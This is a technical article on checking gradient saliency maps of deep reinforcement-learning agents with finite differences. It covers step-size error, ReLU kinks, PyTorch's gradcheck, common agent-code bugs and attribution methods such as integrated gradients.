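# Finite-difference checks of gradient-based saliency in deep reinforcement learning

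## Value functions, saliency maps and what a numerical check can test

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. A saliency map is an image that scores each input pixel for its importance to a network output. Researchers usually compute the scores by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training. In a finite-difference check, they change the input by a known amount, run the network again, and compare the change in the output with the change expected from the map. Most published comparisons on trained agents use visible changes, such as blurring or covering part of the screen. There seems to be no dedicated study of checks on value estimates that use steps small enough to approximate a derivative. The two kinds of comparison can lead to opposite conclusions about the same map,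 so a result means little unless the size of the change is known.

### The agent and its value estimates

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. In Atari games, the usual test bed, the observation is a stack of the last M screen frames, s = (x_{t−M+1}, …, x_t), because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The agent aims for a large discounted return, r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

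The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better action a is than that average. Computing these expectations exactly is infeasible in all but very small games, so a network estimates them. From here on, V and Q stand for the network's estimates, because a saliency map can only describe the network. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the stack of frames as input and outputs one Q-value per action. In an actor-critic agent, the actor outputs action probabilities and the critic outputs V.

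Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that contains a separate estimate of V. Their dueling network starts with shared convolutional layers and then splits into two streams, one ending in a single number V(s) and the other in one number A(s, a) for each action. Simply adding the streams to get Q does not pin them down, because anything added to V and subtracted from every A leaves all the Q-values as they were. The final module therefore subtracts the mean advantage over the n actions:

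Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/n)·Σ A(s, a′)

Wang and colleagues also considered subtracting the largest advantage, which would make V equal to the Q-value of the best action. They chose subtracting the mean because it made training more stable, even though V is then off by a constant.

That offset affects saliency because, although it is the same for every action, it can differ between states, so its gradient with respect to the pixels need not be zero. Averaging the formula over the actions cancels the advantage terms and leaves V(s) equal to the mean of the Q-values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has two actions, and a car ahead lowers the Q-value of driving straight on from 5 to 1 but leaves the Q-value of steering away at 5. The V stream drops from 5 to 3, although the best available action is still worth 5. A map of the V stream could mark the car, and a finite-difference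 check could confirm it, even though an agent that always takes the best action has lost nothing.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that the outputs of value-based agents encode the value of the current state along with other information. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a network trained on the submarine game Seaquest had an average state value of about 15, while the values of its best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average. The size of an output does not determine the size of its gradient, but a saliency map of a Q-value may still mostly reflect how good the situation is and show little about why one action beats another.

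### How the gradient became a picture

The input gradient of V is the vector of partial derivatives ∂V/∂x_i, one for every pixel in every frame of the stack. Each entry is the rate at which V changes as that pixel's value changes and all the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used such gradients as saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013, and Wang and colleagues later applied the method to reinforcement learning. They took the absolute value of the gradient of V with respect to the input frames, and did the same for the advantage of the top-ranked action. They displayed each map in the red channel of an image, with the grey game frame in the green and blue channels.

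In the racing game Enduro, the V map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was immediately in front. This fits the idea that the choice of action matters only when a collision is near. But the printed figure covers only two moments of one game, and this interpretation is based on looking at the maps, without measuring any change in the network's outputs. Taking the absolute value also removes the gradient's sign, so the map cannot show whether brightening a pixel at the horizon would raise or lower V.

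Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, credited Wang and colleagues with the idea and applied it to DQNs trained on Breakout, Pacman and Seaquest. They computed the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and laid it over the game frame. In describing the method, they did not specify whether they took absolute values or how they reduced several Q-values to one picture. Anyone repeating the work as a numerical check would need both details.

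Their Seaquest maps are open to interpretation. The player in Seaquest must rescue divers and shoot enemies. In one frame, the diver stood out in the map and the agent shot at it, which Zahavy and colleagues took as a sign that the network had mistaken it for an enemy. In another, both the diver and an enemy stood out, and in a third the diver did not show up at all. They also found that the network's value estimates were no higher in states with an available or collected diver. This is compatible with the diver standing out in a map, because V can have a steep slope at the diver's pixels even if its average is the same in states with and without divers, which differ in many other ways. Isolating the diver's effect on V would require comparing the same frame with and without the diver.

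Later papers extended the method. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows absolute gradients of both the value and the policy outputs for a game-playing agent. The maps were bright around a monster in a shooting task and around medical kits in a gathering task, which the paper treats as a sign of reasonable learning. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied an agent that had to pick up a key, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then open a door to reach a reward of ten points. For each pixel, they squared the derivatives of V with respect to the three colour channels, summed them and took the square root. They smoothed the result with a Gaussian filter two pixels wide, divided it by the 97th percentile over the whole episode, and used it to set the brightness of each pixel in the frame, which made the key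 stand out clearly.

That processing makes the picture legible, but the numbers in it are no longer derivatives. The filter spreads sensitivity from each pixel to its neighbours, and the scaling gives everything in the top three per cent the same full brightness. A numerical check should compare the measured changes with the gradients before smoothing, or apply the same steps to the measured changes.

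### Gradients as masks during training

Other researchers were dissatisfied with gradient maps and turned to blur-based saliency, and a later survey found that researchers often didn't test the claims they drew from agents' saliency maps. Gradient maps stayed in use, and some recent methods use them to help train the agent. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the plain gradient ∂Q(s, a)/∂s as the simplest gradient-based map. The method turns a saliency map into a binary mask, applies it to the observation, and adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the Q-values of the masked and original images.

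A method from 2026 ranks pixels by the gradient directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on recorded experience without any task reward, so that a task can come later in the form of a vector z. Their network estimates successor features ψ, which are expected discounted sums of future features of the scene, and the product of ψ and z gives a Q-value. The steps that concern saliency are these:

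- compute the gradient of Q with respect to the observation;
- keep the pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes and mask out the rest;
- train the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into internal features, to predict the next state's features from the masked image and the action;
- train it also to recover the action from the masked image and the next state's features.

The same two prediction tasks also run on the unmasked image, and a weight β sets how much the masked versions count. Sun and colleagues varied β on four tasks with a simulated walking body, using one dataset and four random seeds per task. The average score rose from 341 without the masked losses (β = 0) to 373 at β = 0.2 and 439 at β = 0.5, then fell to 396 at β = 1. These scores don't establish whether the masked losses helped because the surviving pixels are the ones to which Q responds. The natural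 control would be a mask of the same size with randomly chosen pixels. The differentiated quantity, which the paper calls the value function, is an action value that depends on a and z as well as on the image, so a finite-difference check of the saliency map has to hold a and z fixed while the pixels change.

### Finite differences and a two-input example

For input number i, the finite difference with step size h is

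(V(s + h·e_i) − V(s)) / h

where e_i is a vector with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. As h shrinks, this ratio approaches the derivative ∂V/∂x_i wherever V has one. For a large change, such as removing an object, there is little point in dividing by anything, and one reports the plain change V(s′) − V(s) between the old observation s and the new one s′. Measurement of this kind costs one extra run of the network for each altered input, whereas a single backward pass returns the whole gradient. Its attraction is that it treats the network as a box with an input and an output, and so does not depend on the code that computed the gradient.

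An example small enough to work by hand will make the differences visible. Let x1 be the brightness of a coin and x2 the brightness of an enemy, both between 0 and 1, and let the value estimate be

V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 0.2)

Here ReLU(u) is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues placed this rectifier between the layers of the dueling network. It gives V a kink, or a jump in slope, wherever its argument crosses zero. The observation to examine is x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.6.

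In the forward pass, the coin's unit receives 1 − 2·0.9 = −0.8 and outputs 0. The enemy's unit receives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and outputs 0.4. So V = 1 − 0 − 0.5·0.4 = 0.8.

In the backward pass, the chain rule multiplies three slopes for each input: that of V with respect to the unit's output, that of the ReLU at its current argument, and that of the argument with respect to the input. For the coin these are −1, 0 and −2, with product 0. For the enemy they are −0.5, 1 and 1, with product −0.5. The gradient is therefore (0, −0.5), and the saliency map in the style of Wang and colleagues is (0, 0.5), which shows the coin as dark and the enemy as bright.

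The zero for the coin comes entirely from the middle factor. If x1 were below 0.5, the coin's unit would be on and V would rise by 2 for each unit of brightness. Above 0.5, the unit is off and V no longer depends on x1. The coin has already had its full effect, which is called saturation.

### What "faithful" can mean

Asking whether a saliency map is faithful can mean asking whether backpropagation returned the right derivative, whether that derivative describes the network's response to changes of a size that matters, or whether that response matches the change's effect on reward in the environment. A map can do well on one of these questions and badly on the next, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

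Whether the program computes the derivative correctly is a software question. In the example, a correct program returns (0, −0.5), and one can check the result by taking small steps in x1 and x2. A mistake could be as simple as differentiating a Q-value when the caption names V. An exact match would establish that the program differentiates the right function, but not whether a slope is what one wanted to know.

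The derivative describes the effect of a small change in the input, but objects in a game usually appear or disappear rather than fade slightly. The zero slope for the coin is correct at x1 = 0.9, but it describes V only while x1 stays above 0.5. This matters for masking methods more than their descriptions suggest, because they rank pixels by the effect of a tiny change and then make a large one. In the two-input example, if the mask could keep only one pixel, the rule of Sun and colleagues would keep the enemy and black out the coin. The consistency term in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* at least pushes the network towards giving the same Q-values with and without the mask. Sun and colleagues use the masked image to predict features and actions, and those losses do not directly constrain Q under the mask.

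A test that only probes the network cannot check whether the network matches the environment. In Enduro, for example, editing the digits of the bright score display in the observation might well affect V, but the cars on the road and the points still to be won would stay the same. To learn about reward, an experimenter has to change the state of the game, let play continue and record what the agent collects.

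Even then, the check must specify which return V should match. The agent of Hung and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 per step and took 15 steps a second, so over the 30 seconds of apple collecting, or 450 steps, discounting reduces the ten points behind the door to roughly a ten-millionth of a point. A critic that estimated the discounted return accurately would hardly respond to the key. The key was bright on the map because the training method adds a later value estimate to the reward at the earlier moment that the agent recalls from memory. The network's response therefore fits the undiscounted return, in which the key makes a difference of ten points, but is far from the discounted return. A check of the map against the environment could succeed or fail depending on which return it used.

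## Checking the derivative with very small steps

Finite differences can show whether backpropagation returned the right derivative. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists testing gradient code as one of their two main uses in machine learning, along with estimating derivatives of functions that have few inputs and that one can run but not differentiate. The test takes a few lines of code, but its result depends on the step size, which can be too small as well as too large.

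### How large the step should be

The ratio (V(s + h·e_i) − V(s)) / h is a forward difference, because it steps in one direction only. A central difference steps the same distance both ways:

D(h) = (V(s + h·e_i) − V(s − h·e_i)) / (2h)

Write V′, V″ and V‴ for the first three derivatives of V with respect to input i. The Taylor series on the two sides is

V(s ± h·e_i) = V ± h·V′ + (h²/2)·V″ ± (h³/6)·V‴ + …

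Subtracting one side from the other cancels the terms in V and V″, and dividing by 2h leaves

D(h) = V′ + (h²/6)·V‴ + …

In a central difference, the V″ terms cancel and the truncation error is h²·|V‴|/6, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. In a forward difference, the V″ term remains, so the error is h·|V″|/2 and halving the step only halves it.

The other error comes from the computer's limited number of digits. If each computed value of V can be off by δ, the numerator of D(h) can be off by 2δ, and dividing by 2h turns this into δ/h. The total error is therefore at most about

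E(h) = h²·|V‴|/6 + δ/h

As h shrinks, the first term falls and the second grows. The slope of E is zero where h·|V‴|/3 = δ/h², which gives the best step:

h* = (3δ / |V‴|)^(1/3)

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) gives the same formula, with bounds in place of δ and |V‴|. For forward differences, *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) gives a best step of 2·√(δ/|V″|) and an error of at most 2·√(δ·|V″|). A 32-bit number near 1 is accurate to about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ and a 64-bit number to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. With V and its second and third derivatives all near 1, the formulas give these values:

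| Arithmetic | Best central step | Error at that step | Best forward step | Error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0056 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00049 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 64-bit | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

When brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The best step in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.006, close to the smallest change possible in a real frame.

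These are best cases, because every layer of the network adds its own rounding errors. Comparing the network's outputs for the same observation in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the real δ. This δ also grows with V. At V = 15, about the average in the Seaquest network, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are eight times as far apart as they are between 1 and 2. An eightfold δ doubles the best step to 0.011.

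V‴ is unknown in advance, so the step size has to come from a rule of thumb. In *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations*, Shi, Xuan and colleagues (2021) used the cube root of machine precision (the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number), multiplied by |x_i| when |x_i| exceeds 1. For pixels between 0 and 1, this rule gives a step of 0.0049 in 32-bit arithmetic and 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 64-bit. They saw no need to refine it on smooth, noise-free test problems.

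Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured the error curve on a small, randomly initialised network with smooth tanh units. Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy differential equations, so training them requires derivatives with respect to the inputs, as does computing a saliency map. The error plotted against the step size formed a V, and its lowest point moved with the number format as the cube-root formula predicts. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3. For a pixel, that is nearly a third of the way from black to white, so an agent that runs in bfloat16 needs to be converted to a more precise format before any small-step check.

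Mikulski and Uhl try many step sizes and keep the one whose result agrees best with backpropagation. This suits their purpose, which is to replace backpropagated input derivatives with a substitute that takes less computation. In a check it would be circular, because it selects the step most favourable to the gradient being tested. It is better to plot the disagreement for a range of steps. As the step shrinks, the disagreement falls until rounding error dominates if the gradient is correct, but levels off at the size of the gradient's error if it is wrong.

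### One random direction in place of every pixel

An Atari agent commonly receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or N = 28,224 inputs. A full saliency map takes 28,225 passes through the network with forward differences and 56,448 with central differences. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, describes this growth with the number of inputs as the main obstacle to numerical differentiation in machine learning. The computation is manageable for a single observation, since batches of 256 reduce the 56,448 passes to 221 calls. For hundreds of observations, it is better to perturb all the pixels at once.

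Draw a random vector u with N entries and length 1, and compute

(V(s + h·u) − V(s − h·u)) / (2h)

By the chain rule, this quotient should match the dot product g·u = Σ g_i·u_i, where g is the gradient from backpropagation. The comparison takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It needs the raw gradient with its signs, not a map of absolute values.

Let e be the error in the gradient, g minus the true gradient. A check along a single direction u measures only e·u. If u is equally likely to point anywhere, e·u has a typical size of |e|/√N, and here √N = √28,224 = 168. So a gradient that is off by 0.1 at one pixel and right everywhere else will typically differ from the quotient by only about 0.0006. That is clearly larger than the errors in the table above, but a check with a tolerance of 0.001 would miss it. An error of 0.001 at one pixel produces a difference of only about 0.000006,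 which is hidden by rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic but still easy to detect in 64-bit.

The check can also miss an error by chance, because e·u is less than a tenth of its typical size for about 8 per cent of random directions. The chance that this happens with three independent directions in a row is about 1 in 2,000, and with five it is about 3 in a million. Five to ten directions per observation are therefore enough to find an error that is well above the rounding error. Estimating the size of the error takes more directions. With fifty, 168 times the root mean square of the disagreements estimates |e| to within about 10 per cent.

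The direction of the gradient itself, u = g/|g|, gives the strongest signal, because the quotient should then equal |g|, but it can miss bugs. If a bug has set the gradient to zero in the three older frames, for example, this u leaves those frames unchanged, so the quotient still matches. Random directions over the whole stack would catch the bug. Once they have found a disagreement, directions limited to one frame or one patch can locate it. These also give a stronger signal than random directions over the whole stack, because within an 8 × 8 patch of one frame, the factor of 168 drops to 8.

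### Kinks

The error formula assumes that V is smooth. A network made only of linear layers and ReLU units is linear between its kinks, so V‴ is zero there and a central difference has no truncation error. A step that crosses a kink can introduce error. Shi and colleagues left non-smooth functions out of their tests and called robust differencing of them an open research question.

Take the two-input example again, V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 0.2), with the enemy's brightness x2 at 0.6 and the coin's brightness x1 now at 0.495. The coin's unit receives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so it is just on, and the derivative with respect to x1 is 2. With h = 0.01:

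- at x1 = 0.505 the unit is off, and V = 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- at x1 = 0.485 the unit outputs 0.03, and V = 1 − 0.03 − 0.2 = 0.77.

With h = 0.01, the central difference is (0.8 − 0.77)/0.02 = 1.5, although backpropagation correctly returns 2. The backward difference is (0.79 − 0.77)/0.01 = 2, but the forward difference is only (0.8 − 0.79)/0.01 = 1 because half of the forward step lies beyond the kink, where the slope is 0. A kink at distance d < h from the point, where the slope changes by J, adds an error of |J|·(h − d)/(2h) to the central difference, which here is 2·0.005/0.02 = 0.5. The error vanishes once h is smaller than d, so h = 0.004 gives the correct value of 2.

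A program can detect such crossings by recording which ReLU units are on at s + h·u and at s − h·u and comparing the two lists. The inputs that produce a given list are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region. If the two lists match, no unit switches anywhere between the two points, and any disagreement between the quotient and the gradient must come from rounding or a mistake. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, also has kinks, so the program must also compare which neighbour was largest. An agent for the platform game CoinRun used a smoother kind of pooling, which its designers chose for more continuous gradients.

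If the lists differ, the remedy is a smaller step. This is the best reason to run the check in 64-bit arithmetic, because in 32-bit a step small enough to avoid the kinks may be so small that rounding error dominates the result. If a crossing remains even at tiny steps, the observation lies almost on a kink. Such cases belong in a separate count, since dropping them without reporting them would make the agreement look better than it was.

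At a kink, V has no derivative to check. At x1 = 0.5, where the coin's unit receives 0, the slope of V is 2 on the left and 0 on the right, and the central difference gives their average, 1. The result of backpropagation depends on the slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set that slope to 0, although any value from 0 to 1 would be mathematically defensible. With this convention, backpropagation returns 0 in the example.

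In exact arithmetic, almost no input would land on a kink. To test how often this happens on a computer, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They computed the gradient of the training loss once with the slope at zero set to 0 and once with it set to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 40 per cent of the weight sets gave different gradients on at least one small batch of images. All of them did in 16-bit arithmetic, and none did in 64-bit. Only 0.0002 per cent of batches were affected in 32-bit, but on those the median difference was 25 times the length of the gradient. These gradients were with respect to weights, so the rates may not carry over to saliency maps. The problem could well be worse for game screens, because they often contain large areas of pure black, and a first-layer unit without a bias receives exactly 0 from a black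 patch.

The convention can even produce a number that matches the slope on neither side. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)/3. At x = 0 its slope is 1/3 on the left and 2 on the right, so any value between them would be reasonable, but backpropagation returns 0. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) gives a simpler example, ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w). This function equals w everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at w = 0. The same paper proves that networks with bias parameters avoid such answers if the slope assigned to ReLU at zero lies between 0 and 1. However, the theorem covers derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, and a saliency map needs derivatives with respect to its inputs. Shifting the observation by a tiny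 random amount before the check moves it off the kink and avoids the problem.

### What PyTorch's gradient checker does

PyTorch's gradcheck function runs such tests. According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the default mode computes the full table of derivatives twice, once by backpropagation and once by central differences, one input at a time, and compares the two tables entry by entry. The fast mode compares just one number from each method. It moves the input along a random direction u of length 1 and, if the function has several outputs, combines them with a random vector v. Because V has a single output, this is the random-direction test above.

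The default settings of PyTorch's gradcheck suit 64-bit arithmetic. The step is 10⁻⁶, and an entry passes if the numerical and backpropagated values differ by at most 10⁻⁵ plus a thousandth of the numerical value. In *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user found that a plain linear layer failed the check, with a numerical derivative of 0.3278 where backpropagation gave 0.3346. Rounding is the likely cause, because a linear layer has neither kinks nor truncation error, and in 32-bit arithmetic δ/h is 6.0 × 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁶, or 0.06, for an output near 1. The advice in the thread was to convert everything to 64-bit or raise the step to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Fast mode has a further problem in 32-bit arithmetic, because the default step moves each of 28,224 pixels by only about 10⁻⁶/168, or 6 × 10⁻⁹, and a bright pixel rounds back to its old value.

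The tolerance matters as much as the step. With a fixed allowance of 10⁻⁵, a gradient of all zeros passes the check in default mode wherever the true derivatives are smaller than that. This can easily happen for pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, where a derivative of 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.000008. In fast mode, a test can fail even though every entry is within tolerance, because small errors of the same sign can add up along a direction. PyTorch's *Implement faster gradcheck but not enabled for most things (#54480)*, a record of the code change that introduced fast mode, includes a warning message for this case. For saliency, a sensible scale for the tolerance is |g|/168, the typical size of g·u.

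PyTorch's gradcheck tests the derivative of the function that the user supplies. The saliency program may differentiate a different output or process the result afterwards, so it is safer to compare the finite-difference quotients with the array that the program uses to draw its map. Methods that alter the backward pass on purpose, such as guided backpropagation, will fail this comparison even when the code has no bug.

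### Faults special to agents

The code around an agent's network makes it easy to compare a difference quotient with a gradient that doesn't correspond to it. Most of these mistakes produce a recognisable pattern in the ratio of the quotient to the gradient.

A pixel-scaling mismatch is the easiest to recognise, because if the step is in raw units from 0 to 255 and the gradient refers to pixels after division by 255, the quotient is 1/255 of the gradient at every pixel. If the program stores observations as whole numbers, a step of 0.006 is lost to rounding and every quotient is zero. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the downward step at a black pixel, which halves the central difference there. Some agents also normalise each input by its running mean and standard deviation, so the gradient with respect to the normalised input differs from the quotient by a factor that varies from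 pixel to pixel. If the running averages update with every call, the two evaluations use different scales and their difference does not approach zero as h shrinks, so the quotient grows as 1/h.

In a stack of four frames, each screen position appears four times. Changing the pixel in all four frames measures the sum of its four derivatives, while changing it only in the newest frame measures one of them. Both measurements are valid, but a map that shows only the newest frame will not match a check that changes all four. The mismatch is most visible where the derivatives differ in sign between frames, as they may if the network responds to motion.

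In a recurrent agent, V depends on both the current observation and the memory left by earlier ones. Holding the memory fixed while changing the current frame tests the derivative with respect to that frame alone. Testing an earlier frame requires rerunning the network from that frame onward with the memory updating, and the gradient has to pass back through the same steps. Many programs cut the gradient off after a set number of steps, which makes the map exactly zero for older frames even where the quotients are not. Another common mistake is letting each call overwrite the stored memory, so that the second evaluation starts from a different state than the first and the quotient again grows as 1/h.

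Noise has the same effect on a larger scale. Dropout switches off random units, and some agents add random noise to their weights in order to explore. If V varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 64-bit step of 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ gives quotients that scatter by about 1,000. Running the same observation twice reveals the problem, since the two outputs should be identical. Switching the noise off fixes it, as does repeating the same random draw in every pass, including the one that computes the gradient. A larger step doesn't fix it, because with δ = 0.01 the formula for h* gives 0.31, which is too large.

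Some agents train on compressed returns, so the network outputs, say, √(V + 1) − 1 instead of V. The gradient of V is then 8 times that of the output when V is 15, and 4 times when V is 3. Within one observation the ratio is the same at every pixel, but it changes between observations, unlike the ratio produced by a constant scaling mistake. A distributional agent outputs a probability p_k for each of a fixed list of returns z_k, and its value estimate is Σ p_k·z_k. A program that adds up the outputs before backpropagating differentiates Σ p_k, which is always 1. The resulting gradient is zero apart from rounding error, but that error will be visible if the display stretches every map to full brightness.

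Agents often share layers between the actor, the critic and other parts, and programmers sometimes block the critic's gradient at the shared layers so that it does not disturb them during training. The forward pass is unaffected, so V still responds to the pixels, but backpropagation through the same code returns zero, or only the part of the gradient that arrives by another route. Training code may also multiply a gradient by a constant during backpropagation, which makes the map too bright or too dim by that factor. These changes make the map wrong but do not affect the finite-difference quotient, which uses only forward passes.

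A last fault comes from computing many maps at once. The usual shortcut sums V over a batch of observations and backpropagates once. Mikulski and Uhl point out that this is correct only if the observations do not influence one another inside the network. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this condition because it rescales each observation by averages over the batch. In their tests, which used second derivatives, the shortcut was off by 100 per cent with batch normalisation and by 150 per cent with self-attention across the batch. Attention among the patches of a single observation does not cause this error. For batch normalisation, using stored averages fixes the problem. A map that changes when its observation is processed alone is a sign of the fault.

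### A procedure

1. Write down which output the map claims to describe, which input array the gradient refers to, and the scale of that array.
2. Make a 64-bit copy of the network. Freeze all running averages, fix or remove the noise, and restore the memory before every call. Run one observation twice and make sure that the outputs are identical.
3. Compute the gradient with the same code that produces the maps, and keep it as it is before any absolute value, smoothing or scaling. Compare it with the 32-bit gradient behind the published map.
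4. Draw ten random directions of length 1 over the whole input. For each, compute the central difference at steps from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷, and record which units are on at both ends.
5. Compare each quotient with g·u, using only steps that cross no kink. The disagreement should fall to a tiny fraction of |g|/√N. A thousandth is a lenient limit in 64-bit arithmetic.
6. If it does not, test single pixels: some of the brightest, some at random, and some where the gradient is exactly zero. The ratio of quotient to gradient usually points to the fault.
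7. Repeat this for several dozen observations from different parts of play. Report the largest disagreement and the number of directions set aside because of kinks.
8. Plant a mistake, for instance by setting the gradient of one frame to zero, and confirm that the check fails.

The last step guards against a tolerance so loose that anything passes.

A pass shows that the array holds the derivatives of the named output with respect to the named inputs, to within the stated tolerance, for the observations tested and the network as it was set up during the test. The result applies only to changes that don't cross a kink. For example, the saturated coin at x1 = 0.9 passes with a slope of 0, but blacking it out lowers V from 0.8 to −0.2.

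## Which measured change each backpropagation method should match

The small-step check suits the plain gradient, whose entries are slopes of V. Researchers also build saliency maps from backpropagated numbers that are not slopes. A fair test of these maps must first identify what change in V, if any, the numbers describe.

A two-input example shows how much the methods differ. Let V = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2 − 0.2), with the coin (x1) at 0.9 and the enemy (x2) at 0.6. V is 0.8 at these values and 0 when both inputs are 0. Blacking out only the coin lowers V by 1.0, and blacking out only the enemy raises it by 0.2.

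| Method | Coin | Enemy | Measured quantity to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −0.5 | Slope of V |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.3 | Effect of setting one input to zero, to first order |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.0 | −0.2 | V(s) − V(baseline), for the total |
| SmoothGrad, noise width 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.49 | Slope of V averaged over noise |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | −0.3 | V(s), for the total including biases |
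| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | None in the original network |

Grad-CAM is missing from the table because it needs a convolutional layer, which the example lacks.

### Gradient times input

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, x_i·∂V/∂x_i. The product is the effect the pixel would have if V kept its present slope down to x_i = 0, so it should be compared with V(s) minus the value of V with x_i set to zero. For the enemy, the method gives −0.5·0.6 = −0.3, but the measured effect is −0.2 because the slope vanishes below a brightness of 0.2. For the coin, it gives 0 and the measured effect is 1.0. These mismatches measure how far V is from linear over that distance, so they aren't evidence of a bug. A test of the code should instead compare the method's output with the small-step quotient multiplied by x_i.

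Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that the product of gradient and input makes sense as a contribution in a linear model, where the terms w_i·x_i add up to the output. Its main drawback for images, they note, is that a pixel with value 0 gets 0 whatever its slope, so the map can never mark a black ball on a white background. In a game with a black background, the map stays dark at every spot where an enemy might appear, even if brightening those pixels would change V a lot. If the agent subtracts a running mean from each pixel, however, an input of zero means the pixel's average brightness rather than black, so removing the pixel has to mean setting it to that average.

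Multiplying by the image also copies the image into the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of its pixels were zero. So a recognisable game screen in such a map is no evidence that the gradient picked out the right objects.

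### Integrated gradients and the completeness check

The gradient misses the saturated coin. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a saturated unit of the same kind to argue for collecting slopes along the whole way from a baseline s′ to the observation s. Their integrated gradients follow the straight line between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂V(s′ + α·(s − s′))/∂x_i dα

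With a baseline of two zeros, the line runs through the points (0.9·α, 0.6·α). The coin's slope is 2 until α = 5/9, where 1.8·α reaches 1, and 0 afterwards. The coin therefore gets 0.9·2·5/9 = 1.0. The enemy's slope is 0 until α = 1/3, where 0.6·α reaches 0.2, and −0.5 afterwards. The enemy therefore gets 0.6·(−0.5)·2/3 = −0.2.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the entries must add up to V(s) − V(s′), which here is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. This property is called completeness. Checking it takes only two forward passes and doesn't require choosing a step size.

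A program replaces the integral with a sum over m points, which Sundararajan and colleagues place at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With ten points, the coin's slope is 2 at five of them, which gives 0.90, and the enemy's slope is −0.5 at seven of them, which gives −0.21. The total is 0.69, which is off by 0.11 because ten points approximate the integral too coarsely. Twenty points reduce the error to 0.02, and a hundred reduce it to 0.011. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. They usually got within 5 per cent with 20 to 300 points, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

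Applying the check partway along the line helps to locate the error. At α = 0.5, the running total in the ten-point sum is 0.84 and V has risen to 0.85. At α = 0.6, the running total is 0.81 and V is 0.92. Nearly all of the error therefore arises between these two points, where the coin's unit switches off, so extra points are most useful there.

Completeness can also catch mistakes in formulas. For a linear model with weights w, the integral gives w_i·(x_i − x_i′). Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half of that in their discussion of linear models, which violates completeness because the entries would add up to only half the difference in output.

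But the check tests only the total. The entries (0.4, 0.4) also add up to 0.8, and so would a correct map shifted ten pixels to the left. We can test the individual entries by drawing a random vector u and forming the vector with entries u_i·(x_i − x_i′). We then take small central differences of V along that vector at each of the m points, without rescaling it to length 1. Their average should equal Σ u_i·IG_i.

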